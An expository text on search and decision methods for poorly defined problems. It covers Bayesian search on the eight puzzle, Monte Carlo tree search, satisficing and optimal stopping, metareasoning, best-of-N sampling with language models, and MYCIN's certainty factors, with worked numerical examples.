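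The program makes these adjustments by passing messages through the search tree. Each state receives a message based on its own score, one from each state directly below it and one from the state above. A message from below lists how probable the scores in that branch would be for each possible distance of the receiving state. The state multiplies the messages together and scales the results to add up to 1:

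P(distance | all scores) ∝ P(distance | scores elsewhere in the tree) × P(own score | distance) × P(scores in each branch below | distance)

Suppose a state X is equally likely to be 10 or 12 moves from the goal, judging by its own score. The program then looks at Y, one move further on. If X is 10 moves away, Y is equally likely to be 9 or 11, and if X is 12 moves away, Y is equally likely to be 11 or 13. Y's score is one that occurs in 60% of states at distance 9, 20% at distance 11 and 10% at distance 13. The message from Y to X is therefore:

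- If X is 10 moves away, the probability of Y's score is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4.
- If X is 12 moves away, it is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15.

The probability that X is 10 moves away rises from 50% to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.15), or about 73%. After all the messages have passed, BPS moves to the neighboring state with the shortest expected distance.

This takes little extra computation, because each state needs only a fixed number of multiplications. Unlike Minimin, it also uses the scores of states in the middle of the tree. However, it relies on assumptions about independence. The simple version assumes that a state's score depends only on its own distance from the goal and that no state occurs twice in the tree. But different sequences of moves often lead to the same state, so the program counts some evidence more than once. Hansson and Mayer saw signs that this affected the results even in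 small trees.

### The Eight Puzzle test

Hansson and Mayer measured how often each program made a move toward the goal. They first repeated an earlier experiment with Minimin on 10,000 random positions, and its moves seemed to improve as it searched deeper. They suspected that a few states, which they called beacons, caused this because their scores revealed their exact distance to the goal. They identified 17 of the puzzle's 181,440 states as beacons, all with a Manhattan distance of 3 or less. When they raised the scores of these states to 4, Minimin soon stopped improving, and at great depth it did little better than moving at random. When they restored only the goal state as a beacon, Minimin regained much of its performance.

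A further test used 1,000 positions difficult enough that BPS never came across a beacon. BPS made good moves more than 70% of the time when it searched fewer than seven moves ahead, examining about 175 states. Minimin had to search 25 moves ahead and examine about 6 million states to do as well.

The ratio of more than 30,000 to one exaggerates the practical difference. For each depth, Hansson and Mayer left out positions closer to the goal than that depth. Far from the goal, a large share of the possible moves lead toward it. They noted that random moves from at least 25 moves away are right nearly 69% of the time, so Minimin's 70% at that depth is barely better than chance. They took this as a sign that the comparison favored Minimin, which is fair, but it also means that searching 6 million states hardly improved Minimin's choices. The test is better evidence that Minimin wasted its search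 than of how much search BPS would save against a good rival. It also measured only whether single moves were right, not how many moves or how much time it took to finish a puzzle.

The first version of BPS had another advantage, because its probabilities came from the solutions to every possible position. A second version used only 1,000 random positions and the 500 nearest the goal, which together made up less than 1% of the puzzle's positions. It needed about 750 states to reach 70%, so it still did far better than Minimin.

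Both programs used the same score, so the improvement came from how BPS combined the scores. Hansson and Mayer concluded that "a little inference is worth a lot of search." The AI researcher Paul Cohen argued nearly the opposite, that good strategies for reasoning under uncertainty should not depend on how the solver combines evidence and should still work when assumptions such as conditional independence fail. The Eight Puzzle result is a counterexample to his first claim. His second claim is sensible advice for anyone who cannot check the assumptions, which includes most people with a poorly defined problem.

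### Finding calibration data for a poorly defined problem

Calibrating a score requires finished cases with known outcomes. The eight puzzle provides plenty, because it has an exact goal and a computer can solve every position. An architect could rate each sketch from 1 to 10, but would have no agreed outcome to compare with the rating. Few earlier houses will resemble a new design closely enough to serve as a substitute.

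Solomonoff suggested learning the probabilities from problems that people had already solved correctly. To teach the program knowledge in some other form, such as a rule of thumb, a person could make up a series of examples for it to learn from. With practice, the person could write down the probabilities directly. Solomonoff warned against concluding that the search method had solved most of the problems of AI, because its guarantee holds only if the probabilities already contain all the knowledge needed. Putting that knowledge into the probabilities is much the same task as building an expert system.

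Parts of a poorly defined problem may be easier to calibrate than the whole. The choice of furnace, for example, has a definite test and plenty of earlier cases. An architect's firm could record how often its early cost estimates turned out too low, and correct the next one. BPS allows for this kind of correction because it can update its table as it solves more problems. But an estimate calibrated on houses may be badly wrong if the firm takes on a theater.

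Taking a score at face value requires none of this. Hill climbing can use the architect's ratings even if nobody knows what a 7 means. This makes it the weaker method in Newell's sense, and the only one available at the start of many projects. However, an architect who builds the highest-rated of fifty sketches will often choose an overrated one, for the same reason that Minimin picks misleading states. The architect can reduce this error without using probabilities by getting a second, independent rating of the best few sketches.

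### Objections to putting probabilities on heuristics

Before he developed belief networks, the computer scientist Judea Pearl applied probability to the study of search in his book *Heuristics* (1984). According to Geffner's *Heuristics, Planning and Cognition*, Pearl defined heuristics broadly, as criteria or methods for choosing the most promising course of action, but emphasized functions that quickly estimate the distance to a goal. He used probability to analyze how well such estimates work on average.

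A program that follows a heuristic such as "look at captures first" is still an algorithm, and anyone can count how often it finds a good move. Some opponents of formal methods in AI think it makes no sense to prove that a heuristic method is complete or finds the best solution. This is largely a disagreement about the word "heuristic", which they take to mean something that is not an algorithm.

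Another objection is that a heuristic's past success does not guarantee that it will work in future. The objection applies to any method that learns from experience, and probability at least lets a solver record how often the heuristic has failed. But the record is useful only if the next problem resembles the earlier ones, and the probability calculation cannot establish that it does.

The most important objection for poorly defined problems is about what the probabilities mean. Pearl's analysis did not define "probability" precisely. Hansson and Mayer's probabilities for the Eight Puzzle are clear because each is the share of states with a given score that lie at a given distance. Without such counts, a probability has to be a degree of belief, and the solver must decide how to divide belief among the options. The result may depend on how finely the solver describes the options.

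Suppose someone has lost their keys and has no idea whether they are in the car, the kitchen or the bedroom. Searching the car takes five minutes, and searching either room takes three. If the person gives the three places equal chances, the ratio of probability to search time is 0.33/3 = 0.11 for each room and 0.33/5 = 0.07 for the car, so a room comes first. If they instead give equal chances to the car and the house, and split the house's chance equally between its two rooms, the ratio is 0.5/5 = 0.1 for the car and 0.25/3 = 0.08 for each room, so the car comes first. Both divisions express ignorance, but they lead to different actions. A Bayesian can reply that people usually know something that favors one division, such as where they have found their keys before. This reply works well for lost keys but less well for an unfamiliar illness, where people may have no such knowledge.

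### Learned estimates in game programs

Games avoid the shortage of calibration data because a program can play against itself as often as its computing time allows, and the rules determine who won. From the results, it can learn to estimate the chance of winning from any position.

Monte Carlo tree search is the search method that benefited most from this. The program follows a sequence of moves from the current position and estimates the result, either by playing the game out or by using a neural network. It adds the estimate to the record of every position along the way, and repeats the process thousands of times. *Bayesian optimization for backpropagation in Monte-Carlo tree search* (2020) explains the main difference from minimax, which gives a position the value of its best successor. Monte Carlo tree search instead averages all the results, which is more reliable when individual estimates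 are noisy. Programs that combined the method with deep neural networks surpassed human professionals at Go.

The program also has to decide which move to explore next. The most common version, known as UCT, gives each move its average result plus a bonus for having had few trials:

average result + C × √(ln N / n)

N is the number of trials from the current position, n is the number that began with this move, and C is a constant that sets the size of the bonus. Suppose one move has an average of 0.6 after 100 trials and another has 0.5 after only 4. With C = 1, the first scores 0.6 + 0.22 = 0.82 and the second 0.5 + 1.08 = 1.58, so the program explores the second. The formula accounts for averages being less reliable when they are based on fewer trials, but it requires no prior and no model of the errors in the score.

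Later researchers went back to full probability distributions. Tesauro, Rajan and Segal (2012), in *Bayesian Inference in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, kept a distribution for each position's value and passed it up the tree, using bell curves to keep the calculation fast. Their method substantially outperformed UCT in an artificial test where they knew the true values. *Monte-Carlo tree search with uncertainty propagation via optimal transport* (2023) describes a method that passes an average and a measure of uncertainty up the tree, with the uncertainty shrinking to zero as trials accumulate. These methods share the main idea of BPS, but UCT's success in Go shows that a program can play extremely well with a simpler treatment of uncertainty if its estimates are good and it can collect many of them.

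### Language models that choose experiments

Language models have extended learned guidance to problems outside games. A search like AlphaEvolve's works well when each trial is quick and can be scored exactly. In scientific research, a single experiment can take hours, so it is worth thinking about which one to run.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well AI systems make this choice. They wrote eight open-ended tasks in AI research, such as selecting training data for a language model. The system under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed AI coding agent did the programming. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single H100, a powerful AI chip. They also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, who worked with the same coding agent and limits. They used the best expert attempt on each task as the standard.

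The main measure is the computing time a system needs to reach a given result. A system that reaches a score in 20 hours when the expert needed 40 is twice as efficient. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Efficiency among the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of the final results doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

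The models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result meant anything. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. If identical runs differ by two points, a one-point gain is weak evidence, and always keeping the highest score has the same flaw as Minimin.

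Choosing experiments by p/c would require predicting what each one will achieve. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this ability separately by asking models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the earlier results in the same attempt. They measured each error relative to how much scores had typically changed from one experiment to the next. Predicting that each score would equal the previous one gave an average error of 0.608. The lowest possible error is at least 0.211 because training and scoring vary randomly. The best models closed about half the gap between these two errors, so their predictions are informative, but many experiments are still worth running.

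The tasks also tested choice among fairly familiar options. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 final submissions by AI systems, and it found no components that were new to the literature. There were also none in about 1,600 other experiments from the most efficient attempts, or in the human experts' submissions, so the result is not evidence that the experts were more inventive. The successful systems mostly combined known techniques, which is a good strategy when some combination of them solves the problem.

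Jaffe and Sherburn made four of the tasks less well defined by withholding the score. The systems knew someone would score their final result, but not how, and they could not check their progress. In nearly every attempt, they built their own test. Claude Opus 5.0 often used public data chosen to match its guess about the hidden test. The older Claude Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and results on that data often predicted the real score poorly. Measured against experts who could see the score, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither fall was statistically significant. The experts did not attempt this version, so nobody knows how much their efficiency would have fallen.

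Even these versions gave the system a problem to work on. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) reports that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu, Ning et al., 2026) gave six models the scientific literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with research published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of that research but fell far short on concrete approaches. This comparison measures how well the models predict what a research community will do, so a good proposal could score poorly because the community neglected the idea.

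Expert opinion is another possible standard. Anthropic built a benchmark from the preferences of experienced AI safety researchers, who compared pairs of research proposals. Although the benchmark focused on cases where people agreed, Anthropic estimated that another researcher would agree with the benchmark's choices only 77% of the time. A system can learn to predict such preferences, but calibrating them as evidence of success would require knowing which proposals worked.

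## Deciding when to stop

A search for a single prize ends when the solver finds it, but most poorly defined problems have no such end point. An architect can always draw another sketch, and it may be better than all the earlier ones.

### Taking the first acceptable option

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon proposed that people often set a standard, examine options one after another, and take the first that meets it. This procedure later became known as satisficing, a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice". In his example, a homeowner considers $15,000 an acceptable price, so any offer of at least that much is satisfactory and any lower offer is not. One objection is that this rule treats $16,000 and $25,000 alike, though a rational seller would prefer $25,000. Simon answered that the seller may never face that choice, because offers can arrive one at a time and the seller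 has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next.

Simon tried the idea on two middle-game chess positions. Sixteen moves, eight by each player, allow about 10^24 sequences. He looked for a move that seemed to lead to a clearly won position, then checked the opponent's replies to it. He had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each position.

Satisficing does not require a full list of options, because the search ends at the first acceptable one. It also does not require probabilities or a single scale of value. Someone comparing jobs by salary, climate and prestige can set a minimum for each, whereas maximizing expected utility would require them to decide how much salary a better climate is worth.

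The standard, which psychologists call an aspiration level, changes with experience. It rises when acceptable options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. A persistent searcher may look for more options instead of lowering the standard. Simon gave students and friends a problem in which one choice could bring a large profit or ruin, and nobody could compute the chance of either. They were extremely reluctant to choose from the options he offered and tried to invent safer ones.

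The paper does not explain where the first standard comes from or how fast it should change. In a footnote to his 1953 draft, Simon left the question of how to set the standard rationally to a later paper. The choice of adjustment rule can matter a great deal. In *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing*, Wall (2021) simulated organizations whose managers adjusted their standards in this way. When the managers' decisions depended more on one another, the standards swung up and down and sometimes became negative, so managers would accept a change for the worse. The managers also searched so intensely that they risked destabilizing the organization.

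### Calculating the standard

In an appendix, Simon showed how a seller with enough information could calculate the right acceptance price. It equals the average price the seller can expect after refusing today's offers and choosing well from then on. Suppose the seller has three days and gets one offer a day, which is equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000. On the last day the seller must take any offer, so the average price is $15,000. On the second day the seller should therefore refuse only $12,000, and can expect (18,000 + 15,000 + 15,000)/3 = $16,000. On the first day the seller should accept only $18,000, because the other two offers are below $16,000.

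Simon pointed out that this calculation needs almost complete information about future offers. He expected a seller without that information to start with a high price, watch the offers and adjust. He thought this "more bumbling kind of rationality" was good enough in many practical situations.

Without a deadline, and with the freedom to go back to earlier options, the calculation becomes simpler. Dean (2017), in *Search and Satisficing*, a set of lecture slides, derives the rule that a searcher should continue as long as the expected improvement from one more look exceeds its cost. If k is the cost of a look and f describes how the values of the options are distributed, the searcher should stop at the first option worth at least u*, where:

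k = ∫ (u − u*) f(u) du, taken over all values u above u*

Suppose the options' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each look subtracts 0.02 from the final payoff. If the best option so far is worth 0.7, the next one will be better 30% of the time, by 0.15 on average. The expected improvement is 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.045, which is more than 0.02, so another look is worthwhile. At 0.8 the expected improvement is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, which equals the deduction. The best policy is therefore to take the first option worth at least 0.8. On average this takes five looks and finds an option worth 0.9, for a net payoff of 0.9 − 0.10 = 0.80. A searcher who decided in advance how many options to examine would do best with six, for an average net payoff of 0.737.

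A satisficer whose standard happens to be 0.8 does exactly as well as the optimal rule without knowing anything about the distribution, but the same standard works badly for other distributions. If the values are spread between 0 and 2, the right standard is about 1.72, and a satisficer with a standard of 0.8 ends up with 1.37 on average instead of 1.72. If they are spread between 0 and 0.5, the right standard is about 0.36, and the same satisficer searches forever. Simon's adjustment helps when the values are low, because repeated failure lowers the standard, but when they are high it comes too late for the current choice, because the satisficer has already stopped.

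Sometimes no fixed threshold works. Suppose a buyer could be in either of two markets and doesn't know which. In one, every option is worth 0.3, and in the other, half are worth 0.5 and half are worth 1. A buyer who sees 0.3 should stop, because every other option is worth the same, but a buyer who sees 0.5 should continue, because the next option has an even chance of being worth 1. The right policy therefore accepts the worse option and rejects the better one, which no threshold can do. Dean warns that the derivation assumes the searcher learns nothing about the distribution while searching. But someone with an unfamiliar problem learns about it from almost every option.

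### Options of different kinds

*Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) extended the rule to options with different costs and prospects. Each option has its own threshold, called a reservation price. The searcher examines the option with the highest reservation price first, and stops when the best result so far exceeds the reservation price of every remaining option.

In Weitzman's example, a firm can develop two technologies but will use only one. Alpha costs 15 to develop and will save either 100 or 55, with equal chances. Omega costs 20 and has a 20% chance of saving 240, but otherwise saves nothing. Without the delays and interest in the original example, alpha's reservation price is 70, since an even chance of gaining another 30 just covers the cost of 15. Omega's is 140, since a 20% chance of gaining another 100 just covers the cost of 20. The firm should therefore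 start with omega, stop if it succeeds, and develop alpha if it fails. This is worth 78 on average, compared with 75 for starting with alpha, even though alpha is much better on its own. When every option either yields the same prize or fails, the rule ranks them in the same order as p/c.

Weitzman listed situations the model leaves out, including searches where one result is evidence about another, where several options can be explored at once, and where new options appear at random. The rule does not readily generalize to these situations. An architect usually faces at least two of them, since a failed sketch is evidence about similar ones and may suggest an idea that was not on the list.

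### Whether people stop this way

In *Search and Satisficing* (2011), Caplin, Dean and Martin tested the theory by asking people to choose the largest of several sums written in words, such as "four plus eight minus four". There were 10, 20 or 40 sums to choose from, each with three or seven operations. According to Dean, people failed to choose the largest sum 7% of the time in the easiest version and 65% of the time in the hardest. In another part of the experiment, people could change their selection while they searched, which showed when they were satisfied.

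Most people examined the sums one at a time and stopped when they found a satisfactory one. Their standards were lower for the longer sums, as the optimal rule predicts when each look takes more effort. But their standards also rose with the number of options, from 9.54 for ten short sums to 15.54 for forty. The optimal standard doesn't depend on the number of options, because another look takes the same effort and offers the same chance of improvement however many remain. The experiment supports satisficing as a description of behavior, but only partly supports the idea that people set their standards optimally.

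### The price of proving that a solution is best

Search programs such as those for the eight puzzle traditionally guaranteed the shortest solution. *The Optimality of Satisficing Solutions* (Hansson and Mayer, 2013), a paper from a 1988 workshop, argued that this was the wrong goal, because a solution's value to the user also depends on the time spent finding it.

They compared the user to a general who has to choose one of two colonels to draw up a battle plan. One will produce a brilliant and safe plan in three days, and the other a somewhat risky one in less than three hours. If both plans already existed, the general would almost certainly take the first. But the general has to choose before either plan exists, and if time is short, the second colonel may be the better choice.

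The decision to stop also depends on the user's attitude to risk. Suppose a program can take a certain solution of 55 moves or gamble on a coin toss between 10 moves and 90. The gamble averages 50 moves, so a program that minimizes expected length will take it. A cautious user might assign a utility of 1 to 10 moves, 0.6 to 55 moves and 0 to 90 moves. The gamble then has an expected utility of only 0.5, so the user accepts 55 moves as good enough. A user who badly needs a short solution might assign 55 moves a utility of only 0.1, and would gamble.

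Hansson and Mayer also argued that no solver can guarantee the best solution when the effort of finding it counts too. Suppose the best path passes through 20 states, and effort is measured by the number of states the program generates. The program must generate those 20 to produce the path. If it generates only those, it has not ruled out a shorter path. If it generates any more, even to check for a shorter path, its solution is not the best, because a program that went straight to the answer would have found the same path with less effort.

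The argument rules out a guarantee, but it measures solvers against a program that guesses every step correctly, which nobody can design without knowing the answer. A solver can still follow the policy with the highest expected utility given what it knows, as Hansson and Mayer themselves proposed. They wanted programs to search until further search had a lower expected utility than making a move, and they were developing such a program as an extension of the system that became the Bayesian Problem Solver.

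In the meantime they tested a simpler system, which chose how many moves ahead Minimin should search on the eight puzzle. The user's utility function gave about the same value to a 20-move solution found in 8 minutes, a 68-move solution found in 6 minutes, and a 93-move solution found in 4. The system predicted how each search depth would perform and picked the one with the highest expected utility. It chose the best depth 88.3% of the time, and its worst choices lost less than 0.1% of the attainable utility.

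This idea differs from Simon's, although it uses his word. Hansson and Mayer's system needs a single utility scale that combines moves and time, and a model of how the program performs on similar puzzles. Simon wrote in 1955 that if pay-offs and the cost of finding options could be measured on one scale, we could speak of an optimal degree of persistence. His central argument, however, was that people do not generally know these costs or have such a scale.

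### The value of a computation

The statistician I. J. Good, who also wrote about computer chess, distinguished two kinds of rationality: maximizing expected utility, and doing so while accounting for the time and effort of thinking. In the 1980s and early 1990s, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the second kind into a method for controlling a program's search. They treated each computation as an action whose value is the expected improvement in the program's decision minus the utility lost through the time it takes.

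Suppose a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 60% with move A and 55% with move B. Analyzing B further has a 20% chance of raising B's estimate to 75% and an 80% chance of lowering it to 50%. If the estimate rises, the program switches to B and gains 15 percentage points, so the analysis is worth 0.2 × 15 = 3 points on average. It is worthwhile if the time it takes reduces the chance of winning by less than 3 points. If the analysis could raise B to 59% at most, it would be worth nothing, because the program would play A anyway. Liu's 1999 summary of the book chapter *Rational Metareasoning* gives these two reasons not to compute: the time used would lose more than the analysis gains, or the result cannot change the decision.

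Judging computations one at a time can undervalue them. Two computations may be enough to change the choice of move together but not separately, and a program that considers each alone will skip both.

Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, worked out the stopping time for a program whose answer improves steadily but ever more slowly, for example while a doctor waits to choose a treatment. If the answer's value after t seconds is 1 − e^(−kt) and each second of delay costs c, the program should stop when the rate of improvement has fallen to c. That happens at:

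t* = ln(k/c) / k

With k = 0.1 and c = 0.04, the program should think for 9.16 seconds. If the case is twice as urgent, with c = 0.08, it should think for only 2.23 seconds. Once c reaches k, it should act immediately.

### Deciding how long to decide

Calculating the value of a computation is itself a computation. Deciding whether that calculation is worthwhile requires another one, and so on without end. Wall reports a related objection from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, that a rule to stop when search uses more resources than its benefits justify may require more knowledge and calculation than ordinary maximizing, although it was meant to require less.

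Horvitz and Breese stopped the regress by working out the formula beforehand. The program then only has to insert k and c, and they treated this step as taking a small fixed time, for example 0.01 seconds. This works if someone already knows how quickly the program improves its answers on such problems and how much harm a delay does. For an unfamiliar problem, estimating k could take longer than solving the problem.

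Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a more general answer, bounded optimality, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They asked which program does best on a given machine in a given environment, instead of which computation is best at each moment. The bounded-optimal program is the one that achieves the highest average utility in that environment among all the programs the machine can run. It may reason about its own thinking or follow a fixed rule. Either way, its score already accounts for the time it uses, so no further level of calculation is necessary.

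In Horvitz and Breese's formula, suppose k is 0.1, and delay lowers the score by 0.04 per second in half of all cases and by 0.08 in the other half. The best program with a fixed computation time runs for 5.1 seconds and scores 0.094 on average. A program that could instantly tell the two kinds of case apart and use the best time for each would average 0.127. Each second spent telling them apart lowers the average score by 0.06, so this program beats the fixed-time program only if telling them apart takes less than about 0.57 seconds. If it takes longer, the fixed-time program is the bounded-optimal choice.

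The exact optimum is usually too hard to find, so Russell and Subramanian also defined a weaker, asymptotic version. A program meets it if, when run on a machine faster by some constant factor, it would do as well on hard enough problems as any other program does on the original machine.

Bounded optimality removes the regress from the running program, but the designer still has to find the program. To compare programs, the designer needs to know what problems will occur, how often, and what the results are worth, and a poorly defined problem specifies none of these. The designer can partly make up for this by trying several programs on real cases and keeping the best. Satisficing with a standard learned from earlier cases might well do best, because it uses almost no computation to decide when to stop.

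### Language models that sample many answers

Language models have made deciding when to stop a practical problem again. A common way to get a better answer is to generate a fixed number of answers, score each with another model, called a reward model, and return the highest-scoring one. This method wastes much of its effort on easy questions and may generate too few answers for hard ones.

Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, applied Weitzman's rule when the distribution of scores is unknown. Their program estimates the upper part of the distribution from the answers so far, calculates an optimistic threshold, and stops when the best answer passes it. The optimism keeps the program from stopping too soon because of a few poor answers.

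They also offered a version for users who cannot put a value on a better answer. The user states how close the result should come to the best 1% of answers to that question, and the program stops at the first answer it estimates to be close enough. This is satisficing with a standard that comes from the problem itself, which is necessary because typical scores differ greatly between questions. In tests with 200 prompts, four language models and two reward models, this version needed 15–35% fewer answers than sampling a fixed number to reach the same quality, except at the lowest standards.

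Drawing answers one at a time makes the user wait. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) therefore allows at most two batches. The program uses the time taken by the first batch to predict how long the second would take. It draws the second only if the expected improvement outweighs the predicted computation and delay, so it accepts a worse answer when the server is slow.

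In simulations where only the number of answers mattered, the program saved 10.1% compared with always drawing 40. It would have saved 25% with perfect knowledge of each answer's rank, so uncertainty about the distribution eliminated more than half of the possible saving. When the penalty for waiting was high and larger batches took proportionally longer, the program saved 28.2%, while a version that ignored the measured time saved 9.9%. When batch size did not affect the waiting time, the program saved almost nothing.

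Both studies judged answers by the reward model's own scores, so they measure how efficiently a program finds a high score. Suppose 1% of answers deserve a top score and another 2% get one by mistake. A program that stops at the first top score will stop at an overrated answer two-thirds of the time, however well it calculated the threshold.

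## Weighing evidence with numbers: certainty factors and belief networks

A high score is evidence that an answer is good, but a solver often has several pieces of evidence, which may conflict. Probability theory has a rule for combining them. In the 1970s, many AI researchers who wrote programs to do this used other rules.

### Why much of AI avoided probability

In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes made an influential argument against attaching a probability to every statement in a program's knowledge. They objected that people do not ordinarily have the information needed to choose the numbers. They also found it unclear how to attach a probability to a statement containing words like "all" or "some".

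Another obstacle was the quantity of numbers needed. A full description of 20 yes-or-no variables, such as a disease and 19 symptoms, requires 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 probabilities. Early Bayesian programs for diagnosis needed far fewer because their builders assumed that a patient has exactly one of the listed diseases and that findings are conditionally independent given the disease. A program for 50 diseases and 20 yes-or-no findings then needs 50 × 20 = 1,000 probabilities for the findings and 49 priors. Heckerman (2016) writes in *The Certainty-Factor Model*, an encyclopedia article from the early 1990s, that these assumptions made the programs practical but were often inaccurate.

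MYCIN, a program built at Stanford, diagnosed blood infections and meningitis and recommended antibiotics. Its team came to use numbers by a different route. The rules in the earlier DENDRAL program stated definite conclusions, and the programmers nested them so that contradictory evidence never arose. The physicians who supplied MYCIN's rules, however, used phrases such as "suggests" and "lends credence to". Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984), in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, recall that nobody found an overall way to nest definite rules for MYCIN, because "the problem was simply too ill-structured". The team could get individual rules from the experts, but the program had to select the relevant ones for each patient and add up the evidence.

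The team first planned to use probabilities and combine them with Bayes' theorem. Shortliffe and Buchanan reported in 1975 that their experts resisted the requirement that the probabilities of a conclusion and its opposite add up to 1. A physician might agree that some findings supported streptococcus to degree 0.7, but not that they supported the opposite conclusion to degree 0.3. The team therefore looked for a number that measured support for a conclusion without implying any support for its opposite.

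### How certainty factors work

A certainty factor is a number between −1 and 1 attached to a rule of the form "if this evidence, then this conclusion". A positive number means that the evidence raises belief in the conclusion, and a negative one means that it lowers it. Shortliffe and Buchanan originally defined a positive certainty factor as the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes:

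[P(H | E) − P(H)] / [1 − P(H)]

If a patient has a 10% chance of an infection before the evidence, the doubt is 90%. Evidence with a certainty factor of 0.6 removes 60% of that doubt, raising the probability to 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64. Evidence against a conclusion has a negative certainty factor, whose size is the share of the existing belief that the evidence removes.

When two rules bear on the same conclusion, with certainty factors x and y, MYCIN combines them as follows:

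- If both are positive, the result is x + y − xy.
- If both are negative, it is x + y + xy.
- If one is positive and one negative, it is (x + y) / (1 − the smaller of their sizes, ignoring the signs).

Suppose two rules support streptococcus with certainty factors of 0.6 and 0.4. Their combined certainty factor is 0.6 + 0.4 − 0.24 = 0.76, because the second rule removes 40% of the doubt left by the first. A third rule with a certainty factor of −0.5 lowers it to (0.76 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.52. Applying the rules in a different order gives the same result.

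MYCIN multiplies certainty factors along a chain of reasoning. If an intermediate conclusion has a certainty factor of 0.76, and the rule leading from it to a diagnosis has a factor of 0.5, the diagnosis gets 0.38. When a rule has several conditions, the program uses the certainty factor of the weakest one. It ignores a condition that scores 0.2 or less, so it avoids asking the user questions that could hardly matter.

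The first version of MYCIN handled conflicting evidence by adding up the support and the opposition separately, then subtracting the opposition from the support. Eight or nine supporting rules could bring the support to 0.999, but a single opposing rule of 0.8 would then reduce the total to 0.199, just below the threshold. Bill van Melle, a member of the team, corrected this by introducing the present formula, which gives about 0.99 in this case.

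Many weak rules can add up to near certainty. Ten rules with a certainty factor of 0.1 combine to 0.65, and thirty combine to 0.96. The experts used certainty factors to express more than the strength of the evidence. A rule about burned patients favors the bacterium *Pseudomonas* over other likely organisms, partly because it is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. In decision theory this concern would be part of the utilities, but a certainty factor mixes it with the belief.

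### The test of MYCIN's advice

MYCIN's builders tested its advice on ten patients with infectious meningitis. For each patient they compiled ten treatment plans: the one the patient had received, MYCIN's, one from a medical student and seven from Stanford physicians. They put the plans in random order and in a standard format to hide their sources. Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, then judged every plan.

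This produced 80 judgments of each prescriber. The specialists approved MYCIN's plans 65% of the time. According to the University of St Andrews' *Case Study*, a summary for students, the five Stanford faculty members scored roughly 40% to 60%, a research fellow 60%, a resident 45% and the student 30%. MYCIN therefore did about as well as the faculty, or better, on these cases. The specialists also rejected about 40% of the best physicians' plans, so part of MYCIN's shortfall from 100% reflects disagreement among experts.

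The judges saw only the treatments, so their ratings are evidence about the whole program and show very little about the arithmetic. In 1979, Bill Clancey and Greg Cooper used the same ten cases to test how much the exact certainty factors mattered. They rounded the number on every rule to coarser and coarser scales. With two intervals, for example, each certainty factor became 0, ±0.5 or ±1.

| Intervals between 0 and 1 | Cases with a different list of organisms | Cases with a different treatment |
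|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 5 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 4 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 3 | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 2 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Even the crudest scale left the treatment unchanged in seven cases. Buchanan and Shortliffe explain that MYCIN's chains of reasoning were short, that a single rule often settled a conclusion, and that one drug works against many organisms. The program seldom depended on how certainty factors were combined, so a different method might have worked equally well. MYCIN's performance came mostly from the knowledge in its roughly 500 rules, as expert-system builders generally maintained.

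### The assumptions inside the rules

Adams, a researcher at Massachusetts General Hospital, analyzed the calculus in 1976. *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* showed that much of it follows from probability theory if the findings are independent of one another in the whole population and within the groups with and without the disease. The physicians who supplied the numbers did not know that they were accepting these very restrictive conditions.

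The two rules for streptococcus show how restrictive the independence assumptions are. If 1 patient in 11 has the infection, then by the original definition a certainty factor of 0.6 raises the probability to 7/11, seven times the prior, and a factor of 0.4 alone raises it to 5/11, five times the prior. If the findings were independent both in the whole population and among infected patients, together they would multiply the prior by 7 × 5 = 35, giving 35/11. A probability cannot exceed 1, so these certainty factors are inconsistent with the assumptions. With 0.6 on the first rule, the second could have at most about 0.06.

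Adams also found that certainty factors can rank two conclusions in the wrong order. If the evidence raises the probability of one conclusion from 80% to 90%, it removes half the remaining doubt, so the certainty factor is 0.5. If it raises the probability of another from 20% to 80%, the certainty factor is 0.75. A program that ranks by certainty factor will place the second conclusion above the first, though the first is more probable. Adams thought MYCIN avoided such problems because its reasoning chains were short and its hypotheses simple, and expected them to cause more trouble in other fields.

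The team had noticed some of these problems. In an internal memo in January 1976, Shortliffe outlined five alternatives and argued that one, which used prior probabilities, deserved careful consideration. The team never implemented it, partly for lack of time but mainly because MYCIN already performed well. Some members also preferred to ask experts for only one number per rule. A month after the memo, Clancey objected in an e-mail that nobody could give a finding a weight that held in every context. Two findings might each suggest a fungal infection but make so little sense together that a doctor would want to know what had happened to the patient.

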